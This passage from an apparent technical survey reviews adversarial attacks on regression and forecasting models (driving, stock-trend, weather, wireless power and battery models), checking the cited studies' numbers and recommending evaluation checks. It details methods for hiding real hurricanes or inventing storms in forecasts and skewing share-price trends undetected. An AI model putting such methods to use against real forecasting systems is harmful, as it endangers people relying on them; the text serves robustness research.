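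The attack on the classifier used Carlini and Wagner's method, which looks for the smallest L2 perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. It targeted both wrong classes for each of 300 images and reached a 100% success rate with an L2 length of 0.82. Each image has 49,152 colour values, so the typical change was less than one brightness level out of 255. A second network, based on a design by Nvidia, needed a length of 121.01. If that figure uses the same 0-to-1 pixel scale, the typical colour value moved by more than half its range, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the altered images as very similar to the originals.

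The attack on the regression model maximised the squared error minus a penalty on the perturbation's length. On 100 images, the squared error grew by a median factor of 2.43. It grew by a factor of more than 20.88 on a tenth of the images, and the largest factor was 69. The corresponding factors for the unsquared error in the angle are about 1.6, 4.6 and 8.3. The perturbations were small, with a median L2 length of 0.05.

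The factor of 69 overstates the damage. The attack raised the largest squared error among the 100 images from 0.002 to 0.014, but the model's mean squared error without an attack was 0.03. If all three figures use the same scale, even the worst attacked image had a smaller error than the model's average. The 100 images must have been unusually easy, and the ratio is large because it divides by a tiny clean error.

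The 100% success rate against the classifier can also mislead. Under the paper's scaling, the boundary between "left" and "straight" is at −3.75 degrees. The change from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees mentioned earlier would therefore count as a complete success against a classifier, while a change from −20 to −10 degrees would count as a failure because both angles are "left".

### Attacks that aim for a threshold

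Deng and colleagues attacked three steering models trained on Udacity data, and counted a change of more than 0.3 as a success. One of their attacks optimises a separate perturbation for each image, and another trains a generator network to produce perturbations. Each also has a universal version, which uses a single perturbation for every image. The table shows the success rates:

| Attack | Epoch | Nvidia | VGG16 |
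|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Optimisation | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Optimisation, universal | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Generator | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| Generator, universal | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

Iterated FGSM took five steps with ε set to 0.01, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.05, even if 0.01 was the size of each step. The generator could change a pixel by up to 0.3. The table therefore doesn't show which method would be stronger if both had the same limit, and there is no comparison with random noise.

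The optimisation attack targets a prediction of f(x) + 0.3. In one example, it moved Epoch's output from −0.042 to 0.267, a change of 0.309. The universal version changed the same prediction by 0.716, but each result counts as one success.

Both steering studies suggest that more complex models are harder to attack, but the evidence is mixed. VGG16, the largest of the three models here, resisted iterated FGSM best. However, the Nvidia model resisted it better than Epoch did, despite having less than a fifth as many parameters.

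Deng and colleagues also tested four defences. Retraining Epoch on adversarial examples reduced the success rate of iterated FGSM to 39.3% at best, but the other four attacks still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time on every retrained model. Defensive distillation, which trains a new model to match the old one's outputs and internal features, cut iterated FGSM's success on Epoch to about 10%. It also weakened the optimisation attack but did little against the generator.

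The other two defences try to detect attacks. Feature squeezing compares the prediction on an image with the prediction on a simplified copy, which has fewer colours or is slightly blurred. It caught 78% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 5%, which would mean about one false alarm every second at 20 frames per second. Monitoring the car's computer can expose attacks that calculate gradients for every frame, because these attacks raised Epoch's graphics memory use by about 50%. A universal perturbation is calculated in advance, so it adds almost no load.

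### Fog as a perturbation

Machiraju and Balasubramanian trained a generator network to turn clear road images into foggy ones that mislead a steering model. To the generator's usual losses, which keep the fog realistic, they added

θ − |f(fog(x)) − f(x)|

with θ set to 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. They meant θ to be the minimum deviation. But θ is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient, and the loss keeps falling after the deviation passes θ. The objective actually rewards the largest deviation the generator can produce. A hinge loss, which stops at zero, would have set a real minimum.

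The results fit this reading. The fog changed predictions by an average of 1.81 radians for AutoPilot and 1.88 radians for Comma AI, both more than three times θ. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that setting θ to 0 spoiled the images and setting it to 1 slowed training. Neither effect follows from the formula, so they may have come from the rule for stopping training or from chance differences between runs.

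Fog that the same generator produced without the extra term provides a good baseline. For AutoPilot, the two kinds of fog altered the images by about the same amount, but its predictions differed between them by an average of 1.09 radians. For Comma AI, the difference was 0.76. The extra term therefore made the fog much more harmful. Still, ordinary fog must have done a lot of damage too. If all these averages come from the same images, it moved AutoPilot's predictions by at least 1.81 − 1.09 = 0.72 radians and Comma AI's by at least 1.12.

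After Machiraju and Balasubramanian retrained the models on generated fog, the average deviations fell to 0.17 and 0.20 radians. This shows that the models learned to handle that kind of fog, but a generator trained against the retrained models might find another kind. Ten people rated about 48% of the adversarial fog images as realistic. Nobody asked them how they would steer, so it is still an assumption that the correct angle stays the same with the fog added.

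### From single frames to the road

All of these tests used recorded images, so a wrong prediction had no effect on the next image. On the road, each steering command changes the camera's next image. A good model may steer an off-centre car back to the centre, but errors can also build up.

Suppose a car is travelling along a straight road at 15 metres per second, with 2.7 metres between its axles, and an attack turns its front wheels 1 degree too far to the right. If the attack affects a single frame at 20 frames per second, the car drifts sideways at about 7 cm per second until the model corrects it. If the attack continues uncorrected, the car is 0.7 metres off course after one second and 2.9 metres after two. Errors that alternate between left and right would mostly cancel out, so a large average error on recorded frames doesn't necessarily mean that the car would leave its lane.

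Wu and Ruan (2021) tested this feedback in *Adversarial Driving* by attacking Nvidia's steering model while it drove a car in a simulator. A moving car has no recorded correct angle to use as a reference, so they applied directional FGSM to the output itself, raising it to steer the car right and lowering it to steer left. They also built a universal perturbation. For each frame in turn, they found a small change that would reverse the sign of the steering command, added it to a running total and shrank the total to fit an L2 budget of 10.

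On a steering scale from −1 to 1, the frame-by-frame attack changed the command by an average of 0.51 to the left or 0.52 to the right. The universal attack changed it by 0.10 or 0.11, and random noise by 0.01. Wu and Ruan don't give the size of the noise, so the comparison with noise is rough. They also report the changes as percentages, with 952% for the 0.51 change and 2,405% for the nearly identical 0.52 change.

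Under the frame-by-frame attack, the car ran off the road within several seconds. This is direct evidence that a large, sustained push in one direction can overwhelm a steering model's own corrections. The universal attack made the car hard to control, and Wu and Ruan argue that even a slight error could cause an accident at a critical moment. But they don't report how often the car left the road or how far it strayed under the weaker universal attack, so it is unclear how large an error has to be to become dangerous.

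### Changing the trend of a stock forecast

Someone who wants to make a share look attractive may care more about the forecast's trend than its accuracy. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, designed two attacks on the trend forecast by N-HiTS, a neural network that read 100 days of a company's share prices and predicted the next 20. Luszczynski trained it on 360 companies in the S&P 500 index, attacked the first 300 days of data for each of 72 others, and averaged overlapping forecasts. The attacks could change each price by up to 2% of that share's median price.

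One attack changes the slope between the first and last forecasts, while the other changes the slope of the best-fit line through all of them. If m is the slope, the attacker minimises c · e^(−dm) to raise it, c · e^(dm) to lower it, or c · m² to flatten it, where c and d are positive constants.

The objectives differ in how they weight the gradient of each day's forecast. For a five-day forecast, the weights are:

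Endpoint slope: (−0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0.25)

Best-fit slope: (−0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2)

Mean absolute error: 0.2 on days when the forecast is too high, −0.2 when it is too low

The slope attacks push early and late forecasts in opposite directions. An attack on the average error has no reason to do so. The results, with slopes in dollars per day, show the difference:

| Attack | Mean absolute error ($) | Endpoint slope | Best-fit slope |
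|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| FGSM | 2.57 | 0.032 | 0.023 |
| Iterated FGSM | 3.38 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Endpoint slope, up | 2.26 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Endpoint slope, down | 2.23 | −0.0002 | 0.018 |
| Best-fit slope, up | 2.49 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Best-fit slope, down | 2.71 | 0.016 | −0.005 |

Iterated FGSM raised the error by 57% but barely changed the trend. The upward endpoint attack doubled the endpoint slope and raised the error by only 5%. Over the 200 days of forecasts, the average predicted rise increased from about $6.70 to $13.50. Someone monitoring only the model's average error could easily miss this larger predicted rise.

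The attack meant to flatten the endpoint slope left the average at 0.018, while the downward attack brought it almost exactly to zero. Luszczynski suggests that the quadratic penalty was too weak, but the attack takes signed steps and has only one slope to control, so the strength of the penalty shouldn't matter. More likely, the downward attack's average is near zero because it also pushes falling forecasts further down, and these cancel out forecasts that are still rising. An average slope of zero doesn't mean the forecasts are flat.

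### Making an altered time series believable

In a time series, the same number can be both an input and a target. The price on day 150, for example, is the target for earlier forecasts and an input to later ones. If an evaluator used the attacker's altered price as the target, forecasts would be scored against a false value. Luszczynski's error-based attacks avoid this by measuring error against the original prices.

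Adversarial training is also awkward because prices serve as both inputs and targets, and each altered 100-day input needs an unaltered 20-day target. Luszczynski judged it infeasible to create a separate file for every segment. Each day's price appears in many overlapping windows, so an attacker's change to it has to work in all of them.

N-HiTS also takes as input features calculated from the prices, such as rolling averages and daily returns. An attacker who altered the prices and features separately could create an impossible record in which they don't match. For example, raising one day's price by 2% raises the five-day average by about 0.4% and that day's return by about 2 percentage points, and lowers the next day's return by about 2 percentage points. Luszczynski's attack recalculates every feature from the altered prices at each step, and backpropagation carries the gradient through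 these calculations to the prices.

Limiting how much an attack can change each price doesn't guarantee a plausible series. If an attack raises one price by 2% and lowers the next by 2%, the return between them changes by about 4 percentage points. For one share in the study, the standard deviation of daily returns was only about 1.6%, so a change that large would stand out. Raising every price by 2% would leave all the returns unchanged.

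Luszczynski trained a small neural network to distinguish price series altered by the slope attacks from real ones. Its accuracy was 52% for the endpoint attack and 56% for the best-fit attack, compared with about 50% for guessing. Another version of the attack used a generator to create whole price series, and a detector identified these with 93% accuracy because they all looked alike. These results cover only one detector design, and the study doesn't compare the slope attacks with random noise.

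### Local attacks on weather forecasts

Neural networks now compete with the physics-based models that weather services have long relied on. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau and Renard, 2026) found that a model called FGN gave better probabilistic forecasts of cyclone locations than the leading European physics-based system for 90% of the 2025 storms evaluated.

Weather data has to look plausible across space as well as time. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much an attack disturbed the usual similarity between neighbouring places and between successive days. Their method, *FABLE*, uses a wavelet transform to split the data into broad patterns and fine detail. For two neighbouring values a and b, the broad part is (a + b)/√2 and the detail is (a − b)/√2. FABLE allows larger changes to the detail because they affect the overall pattern less.

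In one test, they tried to change the forecast temperature at a single US city by 9 to 10 °C and leave the rest of the map alone. The model, CLCRN, used 12 days of data from 1,320 locations to forecast the next 12 days. In the table, which uses standardised units, lower numbers are better for the attacker:

| Attack | Error at the target | Error elsewhere | Average input change |
|---|---|---|---|
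| Random noise, best of several tries | 2.22 | 287.9 | 0.062 |
| FGSM | 0.75 | 1,496.3 | 0.100 |
| PGD | 0.41 | 9.7 | 0.035 |
| Adam optimiser | 0.36 | 2.4 | 0.015 |
| FABLE | 0.37 | 1.3 | 0.014 |

FGSM got fairly close to the target but badly damaged the rest of the forecast. It changes input values by equal amounts, even in places that have little to do with the target. It probably took a single step of 0.1, since the average change was exactly 0.100, whereas the iterated attacks could change a value by up to 2.5.

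FABLE didn't always have the advantage. On global temperatures, with the FourCastNet model, the Adam attack had smaller errors both at the target and elsewhere, although it changed the input more than twice as much. No attack did well on rainfall, where errors at the target ranged from 63.0 to 70.8, compared with 69.0 for random noise.

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, also attacked FourCastNet. They tried to make its forecast for the next day match the weather expected five days ahead, and penalised abrupt or extreme values. One version changed only surface temperature, and another changed it only over part of South America. These perturbations had 0.565 and 0.105 times the L2 length, respectively, of random noise that had little effect on the model. They present this as evidence that small, well-chosen changes do more harm than larger random ones.

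However, the noise covered all 20 weather variables across the globe. The perturbations were about 2.5 and 2.0 times as large as the noise when averaged over only the values that the attacks changed. The local attack also failed to reproduce the target temperatures, possibly because the model mixes information from neighbouring regions.

### Inventing and hiding extreme weather

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a Google model that produces each 12-hour forecast by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Their objective targets a weather variable in a chosen region. To make the model forecast a false storm over London, for example, the attacker maximises the lowest forecast wind speed in the area.

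GenCast takes 40 denoising steps per forecast, and the attack had to span four successive forecasts. Differentiating through every step would have taken too much computing power, so Imgrund and colleagues approximated each forecast with two steps at randomly chosen noise levels. When they used a simpler one-step approximation, the attack had only 59% of its original effect on wind, 72% on temperature and 34% on rain.

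The attack targeted 100 populated places, altering the data two days before the forecast date. With the largest budget, which the paper describes as a 0.25% increase in noise, it raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and 12-hour rainfall by 221 mm on average. Less than a third of that budget was enough to push a typical wind or temperature forecast past the threshold for extreme weather, roughly the top 1% of yearly peaks. Two earlier attacks on diffusion models never reached the thresholds for wind or rain.

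The attack could also hide real events. It removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the forecast and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. For Katrina, the objective lowered the wind at the real landfall site and raised it at another. For the 2006 European heat wave, the objective was to minimize the temperature, and the forecast fell to an implausible 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea. Aiming for a normal summer temperature would have been less conspicuous.

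The 0.25% budget is less strict than it seems. The variances of independent noise sources add, so a perturbation with 7% of the existing noise's standard deviation raises the total standard deviation by only 0.25%. The limit also applies to the globe as a whole, so an attacker who changed only 100 of the 65,160 grid points could move each by about 1.8 standard deviations of the existing noise. Imgrund and colleagues found that a statistical test would detect their attack at most 3.1% of the time, but the test measures only total variance. A test for unusual local patterns might detect it more often.

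A real attacker would face other obstacles. The attack changes the finished weather grid, but someone who controlled a satellite could alter only its measurements, which forecasters combine with data from many other sources. The attacker would also have to keep up the deception as new forecasts replaced old ones.

### Flaws in the model or sensitivity of the atmosphere

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small change in today's weather can have large effects a few days later. A weather model should therefore respond strongly to some small perturbations. An attack reveals a flaw only if the model's response differs from how the atmosphere would respond to the same perturbation.

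Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, found signs of such a flaw. They ran a version of the GenCast attack on 219 extreme rainfall events, changing only wind and temperature. In the examples they show, the rain almost vanished from the target area, and in some cases none of it appeared nearby. Across all the events, the attack also distorted forecasts elsewhere in the world more than their own method did. Their method, which guides GenCast's denoising steps, removed less rain but moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas, as one would expect physically. They conclude that the attack exploits artefacts of the model.

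*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) uses gradients from FuXi, a neural weather model, to find changes to the initial conditions that would grow quickly and alter a cyclone's forecast track. The same changes also grew in WRF, a physics-based model, and affected the surrounding weather in a similar way. Meteorologists use such perturbations to study how predictable a storm is, but the optimisation closely resembles an untargeted attack.

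These findings are compatible because the two studies used different models and objectives. Running each adversarial perturbation through a physics-based model would help separate real sensitivity in the weather from the neural network's error. If both models moved a hurricane's track by 200 km, the shift would mostly reflect real sensitivity, and the danger would lie in the false data. If only the neural network moved it, most of the shift would be the network's error.

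## Do attacks made on one regression model work on another?

An attacker who can't see a model's gradients can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and apply it to the target. Against regression models, these transferred attacks range from much more effective than random noise to no more effective. Much of this variation probably depends on how similar the two models' gradients are.

### What a borrowed gradient achieves

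Let a be the surrogate's input gradient and b the target's. Under an L∞ budget, an attacker who wants a higher output adds ε · sign(a). To first order, this changes the target's output by

ε · b·sign(a)

An attacker using the target's own gradient could shift the prediction by ε‖b‖₁. The ratio of the transferred attack's shift to this white-box shift is b·sign(a)/‖b‖₁, which can be anything from −1 to 1.

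Under an L2 budget, the perturbation is ε · a/‖a‖₂, and the target's output changes by

ε · b·a/‖a‖₂ = ε‖b‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. The fraction kept is cos θ.

Suppose the surrogate is the heart-rate model with gradient (4, −2, 1), and the target is another heart-rate model with gradient (3, 1, 2). With an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attack computed on the surrogate is the perturbation (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). It raises the surrogate's prediction by 3.5 bpm and the target's by 0.5 × (3 − 1 + 2) = 2 bpm. A white-box attack on the target would raise its prediction by 3 bpm, so the transferred attack achieves two thirds of the possible increase. The two gradients differ in sign only on the second feature, which accounts for a sixth of the target's total sensitivity. The transferred attack loses twice that share because it changes this feature in the direction that lowers the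 target's prediction instead of raising it. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the transferred attack raises the target's prediction by 1.3 bpm out of a possible 1.9, because the cosine similarity between the two gradients is 0.70.

Swapping the two models changes the L∞ fraction but not the cosine. An attack computed on the model with gradient (3, 1, 2) raises all three features, which moves the other model's prediction by 1.5 bpm out of a possible 3.5, or 43%. Attacks can therefore transfer better in one direction than in the other, even between linear models.

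The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so a surrogate that reported beats per second would work just as well. The size of the target's gradient still matters, because a target with gradient (30, 10, 20) would keep the same 4/6, but the 4/6 would now amount to 20 bpm. This is one way a transferred attack can harm its target more than its surrogate. LED colours derived from RPNet had such an uneven effect, fooling POS far more often than they fooled RPNet, though they mostly failed to fool CHROM.

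With many features, a surrogate is useful even if it gets the signs right only slightly more often than chance. If the target has 10,000 equally important features and the surrogate gets 55% of the signs right, the attack keeps 55% − 45% = 10% of the white-box shift, about ten times what random signs typically achieve.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, developed this account for classifiers by linearising the attacker's loss. They found that transfer depends on the size of the target's input gradients, their alignment with the surrogate's, and how much the surrogate's loss surface varies. Their experiments on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware supported this. Simpler surrogates typically worked better, because an attack on a complicated model can end at a local peak that other models don't share. *GENADA* (2026), on attacking time-series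 classifiers, recommends training the surrogate on the target's own training set, ideally with a similar architecture and hyperparameters, which requires the attacker to know a lot about the target already.

### When the target moves the wrong way

If the alignment is negative, the target's output moves in the opposite direction from the surrogate's. For a target with gradient (1, 5, 1), the perturbation (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) lowers the prediction by 1.5 bpm. This counts as a success under an untargeted measure that requires a change of more than 1 bpm, but as a failure for a directional attacker who wanted a higher reading. An attacker who can query the target could try both the perturbation and its opposite, then keep the one that works.

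Well-aligned gradients don't guarantee a larger error on the target either. Suppose the true rate is 70 bpm, the surrogate predicts 72 and the target, with gradient (3, 1, 2), predicts 68. An attack on the surrogate's squared error raises the surrogate's prediction to 75.5. The same perturbation raises the target's prediction to 70, the true rate. Because the two models' residuals have opposite signs, raising both predictions increases the surrogate's error but removes the target's. The target's prediction has still moved 2 bpm from its clean value.

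### Between a linear model and a small network

Meng and colleagues tested whether CW-R and IFGSM-R perturbations computed on their ridge regression also worked on their small neural network, and vice versa. They tested this only on the reaction-time data and only with models trained and tested on the same person. The perturbations were less effective on the other model than on the one used to compute them, but Meng and colleagues describe the change in the other model's outputs as dramatic.

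Their evidence is a plot of average outputs, with no success rates for the transferred attacks. The average is informative because upward and downward changes would have cancelled out. Random noise of a similar size left the averages unchanged. But an average doesn't show how many predictions rose by the required 0.2.

This matters most for CW-R, which is designed to raise the surrogate's output by the required amount and no more. In the heart-rate example, the shortest perturbation that raises the surrogate by 3 bpm raises the target with gradient (3, 1, 2) by only 1.7 bpm. If every input behaved this way, the attack would keep more than half of its effect but have a success rate of zero at a threshold of 3 bpm. Similarly, Demontis and colleagues argue that attacks on classifiers tend to transfer better when they use the whole budget to cause a confident error than when they barely cross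 the boundary.

The conditions also favoured transfer, because both models used the same features and were trained on the same person's recordings. An attacker with data only from other people might do worse.

### Power allocation in a wireless network

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation*, Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson (2021) attacked neural networks that decide how much power a mobile base station should use for each user, and compared the attacks' success rates with those of random noise. The simulated system had four cells, each 250 metres square, with five users and a 100-antenna base station per cell. A network received the positions of all 20 users and predicted the power for each of the five users in one cell, and the total power for those five.

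The attacker changes the reported positions, for example by interfering with satellite navigation. The objective is the sum of the five predicted powers, and an attack succeeds if the sum exceeds the base station's limit of 500 milliwatts. This directional attack on a combination of outputs needs no reference value, so the gradient doesn't vanish at the unaltered input.

Manoj and colleagues attacked a small network with 6,981 parameters and a larger one with 202,373. They trained separate versions of each for two precoding schemes, which are ways of shaping the signals sent to different users. Maximal-ratio (MR) precoding is designed mainly to strengthen each user's signal, while multicell minimum mean square error (M-MMSE) precoding is also designed to limit interference. The tests used 500 sets of positions for which both networks kept every cell within its limit before the attack.

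White-box attacks were very effective. With MR precoding and a budget of 30 cm per coordinate, PGD made the small network exceed the limit 46% of the time, compared with 2% for random changes of the same size. The larger network reached 47% with a budget of only 10 cm. The next table shows success rates against the larger network, including attacks computed on the smaller one:

| Precoding | Budget per coordinate | White-box | Transferred | Random changes |
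|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 cm | 85% | 25% | 9% |
| MR | 40 cm | Not tested | 59% | 22% |
| M-MMSE | 20 cm | 90% | 9% | 9% |
| M-MMSE | 30 cm | Not tested | 11% | 11% |
| M-MMSE | 40 cm | Not tested | 13% | 14% |

These results are for PGD, except the 59%, which comes from the momentum attack. With MR precoding, the transferred attack was weaker than the white-box attack but clearly better than noise. With M-MMSE precoding, it was no better than noise, even though the white-box attack succeeded 90% of the time. A model that is extremely vulnerable to white-box attacks can therefore be almost unaffected by attacks transferred from a similar model.

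Near-zero alignment between the two M-MMSE networks would explain this, but Manoj and colleagues didn't measure the alignment. They also tested each precoding scheme separately, so the results don't show whether an attack computed for one scheme would work on the other. With MR precoding and a 20 cm budget, FGSM, the momentum attack and PGD all transferred 25% of the time, so taking more steps didn't necessarily help.

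The success rates don't measure how far the predicted power exceeded the limit. Many clean totals were probably just below it, since random changes of 40 cm pushed 22% of them over. A base station could also scale down all five powers until their sum was back within the limit, although the division of power among the users might still be poor.

### Forecasting models

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) reports changes in error, which can't be compared directly with success rates. If every clean power total were 499 milliwatts, adding 2 milliwatts would give a 100% success rate but change each total by only 0.4%. A large increase in error could also count as a failure if it didn't cross the chosen threshold.

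Su and colleagues used four forecasting models: FreTS, built from simple feed-forward layers; SegRNN, a recurrent network; TimesNet, a convolutional network; and iTransformer, a transformer. Each model predicted the next 96 values of a series from the previous 96. The attacks could change each past value by up to 10%, and each model served in turn as the surrogate for the other three.

The starkest results came from road-traffic data with TimesNet as the surrogate. The table shows the percentage change in each model's mean squared error:

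| Attack computed on TimesNet | TimesNet | FreTS | iTransformer | SegRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | +85.9% | +1.5% | +2.0% | −3.0% |
| PGD | +59.6% | +1.1% | +1.5% | −3.3% |
| Directional FGSM | +105.3% | +0.3% | +0.5% | −3.5% |
| MI-TGAM | +15.5% | +2.2% | +3.1% | −2.7% |

Directional FGSM uses a separate classifier to decide whether to raise or lower each forecast. It was the strongest attack on TimesNet but barely changed the error of FreTS or iTransformer. The large white-box effects depended mostly on details of TimesNet that the other models didn't share.

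SegRNN became more accurate under every attack in this test. A search that used no gradients reduced its error by 3.7%, more than the gradient-based attacks did, so the improvement doesn't mean that SegRNN's gradients pointed the opposite way from those of TimesNet. Almost any perturbation of this size seems to have helped SegRNN on this dataset.

PGD's weaker results probably come from its settings. It started at a random point and took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. A value that started at the wrong end of its permitted range could only return to its original value. If the gradient signs stayed the same throughout, values would end up an average of only three-quarters of the budget away from their originals, while FGSM always used the full budget.

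MI-TGAM is Su and colleagues' own method. Like the share prices in Luszczynski's attack, each reading appears in many overlapping windows but can have only one false value. MI-TGAM adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain the reading, then uses momentum steps to find a single perturbation. Most of their experiments imposed this restriction on every attack. The next table averages the increase in squared error over the four models for white-box attacks, and over all 12 surrogate-target pairs for transferred ones:

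| Dataset | FGSM, white-box | FGSM, transferred | MI-TGAM, white-box | MI-TGAM, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 6.1% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity consumption | 8.0% | 4.4% | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 3.1% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

MI-TGAM transferred best on all three datasets, but the restriction put the other attacks at a disadvantage. They computed a different perturbation for each window, and Su and colleagues then picked one at random for each reading, which made the attacks much weaker. For example, FGSM's white-box effect on TimesNet with the traffic data fell from 85.9% to 3.8%. In the unrestricted test, where the other attacks kept their original perturbations, MI-TGAM still transferred better, though its average effect on the three other models was only a 0.87% increase.

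Attacks also transferred better in one direction than the other. On the electricity-consumption data, FGSM perturbations computed on FreTS raised iTransformer's error by 9.7%, while those computed on iTransformer raised FreTS's error by only 4.0%. Perturbations computed on iTransformer raised its own error by 8.7%, less than those from FreTS did, which is possible because the random mixing had weakened the white-box attack.

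### Averaging away one model's quirks

Su and colleagues plotted perturbations for three variables in one traffic sample. Those from MI-TGAM looked similar across models, while those from the ordinary momentum attack varied widely. Adding gradients from overlapping windows may cancel the components specific to one model and leave those that several models share.

*SEGA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models that score the quality of an image without seeing an undistorted version. These models are regressors with one output, here a score from 0 to 100. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have studied transfer attacks widely on classifiers but hardly at all on these models, and that existing attacks transfer poorly between them. They cite an earlier explanation that different quality models learn different features. An attacker can instead query the target model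 repeatedly, but this can take nearly 10,000 queries for a single image.

Their attack, SEGA, adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages a surrogate's gradients over them. It then averages the results from several surrogates and takes one signed step. The step lowers the score if the target scored the original image above 50 and raises it otherwise, so the attacker needs to know that original score. A final filter removes the most visible changes. On two image datasets, SEGA transferred better than the attacks they compared it with.

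They also derived a limit on how far the averaged gradient ĝ can be from the target's gradient ∇h:

‖ĝ − ∇h‖₂ ≤ (Lσ + C/σ) · c

Here σ is the size of the added noise, L limits how quickly the target's gradient can change, and C is the largest difference between a surrogate's output and the target's. The factor c is approximately √d for an image with d colour values. More noise smooths out more of the surrogate's differences from the target, which reduces C/σ, but it also blurs the target's gradient, which increases Lσ.

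The formula explains this trade-off but is of little use for predicting how well an attack will transfer. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, c is about 388, so the limit may be far larger than the gradient itself. The limit also doesn't shrink as the number of surrogates grows, so it can't show that using several of them helps. A surrogate that always scored images 5 points too high would have exactly the right gradient, even though C would be 5.

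### Low-frequency attacks on battery monitors

An attack can also concentrate on parts of the input that every model is likely to use. In the heart-rate example, changing the second feature moves the two models' predictions in opposite directions. Leaving that feature unchanged and raising the other two by 0.5 reduces the effect on the surrogate from 3.5 to 2.5 bpm, but increases the effect on the target from 2 to 2.5 bpm.

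Min, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating imperceptible adversarial examples via low-frequency aware transfer attacks*, applied this idea to battery monitoring. A battery's state of health, its current maximum charge as a percentage of its original capacity, is continuous, but their models only sort voltage signals into three life stages, with boundaries at 94.37% and 88.33%. Because these models are classifiers, the results are indirect evidence about regression.

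Their attack, LATA, uses a wavelet transform to extract the slow trend in a voltage signal, because gradual changes carry much of the information about a battery's age. If the list of numbers v describes this trend, LATA computes the matrix vvᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of numbers in v. LATA alters the signal to make this matrix less like the original signal's and more like that of a signal from another life stage. It also raises the surrogate's cross-entropy. The pairwise products are meant to preserve the relationships within the trend, so that the altered signal still looks natural.

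Min and colleagues scaled each signal to between −1 and 1 and allowed changes of up to 0.1. They tested seven network designs, giving 42 surrogate-target pairs, and compared LATA with FGSM, PGD and two transfer methods from image classification called TIM and DIM. The results are macro-averaged F1 scores, which combine precision and recall for each life stage and give the stages equal weight. Every model scored at least 0.9995 before the attack. The averages under attack were as follows, with lower scores meaning a stronger attack:

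| Attacker's goal | FGSM | PGD | TIM | DIM | LATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong stage | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| A chosen wrong stage | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

LATA was the strongest attack on 26 of the 42 pairs when any wrong stage would do, and on 33 when the attacker chose the stage. But the results varied widely between pairs. Ordinary PGD transferred almost perfectly between LSTM and GRU, which are closely related recurrent networks. When any wrong stage would do, it cut the F1 score to 0.05 in one direction and 0.03 in the other, while LATA cut it only to 0.32 and 0.36. When the attacks went from a convolutional network to a simple feed-forward one, the target still scored 0.98 under PGD but 0.67 under LATA. Concentrating on the slow trend seems most useful when the attacker has no surrogate similar to the target.

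The study did not compare LATA with random perturbations, so some of LATA's advantage may come simply from making slow changes to the signal. Random noise of the same size and with the same low frequencies would have tested this. All five methods had low success rates at making the healthiest batteries look like the most worn, or the reverse.

As with the steering classifier, the scores depend only on whether a prediction crosses a boundary, so they don't measure how far the attacks would move an estimate of the percentage itself.

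## How can one tell whether an attack has found the worst error?

A successful attack proves that the model's error can be at least as large as the one it caused, but a larger error may exist. A certificate is a proved upper bound on how far the output can move within the budget, so the worst error lies between the error the attack caused and this bound.

Suppose the heart-rate model predicts 72 bpm when the true rate is 70. An attack raises the prediction to 75.5, and a certificate proves that no permitted perturbation can change the prediction by more than 6 bpm. The worst error is then at least 5.5 bpm and at most 2 + 6 = 8 bpm. A better attack could raise the lower bound, and a tighter proof could reduce the upper bound. For a linear model the two bounds are equal, because FGSM reaches the limit set by Hölder's inequality.

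The calculation includes the clean error of 2 bpm because a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and also distinguishes robustness from certifiability. A model may be hard to attack even if nobody can prove it, and a linear model may be fragile even though it is easy to certify.

### Checks that expose a weak attack

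Most studies of regression models report only attacks, so their results depend on how well the attack searched. Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, published a checklist for testing defended classifiers, and much of it applies to regression too. The table adds two checks that suit continuous outputs, the separate runs in each direction and the linear test:

| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
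|---|---|---|
| Raise and lower the output in separate runs | Neither run beats the original attack by much | The residual's sign sent the attack in the less harmful direction |
| Use several random starts | The largest error stops growing as starts are added | A flat starting point or many local peaks |
| Double the number of steps | The error barely changes | Too few steps, or an unsuitable step size |
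| Increase the budget | The worst error never falls | A failing search |
| Try random noise of the same size | Noise does less harm | Uninformative gradients |
| Try transferred or gradient-free attacks | They do less harm than the white-box attack | Gradient masking |
| Attack a linear model | The error equals \|r\| + ε‖w‖₁ | A mistake in the code, such as a wrong sign or wrong units |

The budget check works because a larger budget still permits every smaller perturbation. The attack on a Bayesian model of California house prices, described earlier, fails this check. With a budget of 0.5, it left the predictions further from the attacker's target than with a budget of 0.2, so it missed a better perturbation that the larger budget allowed.

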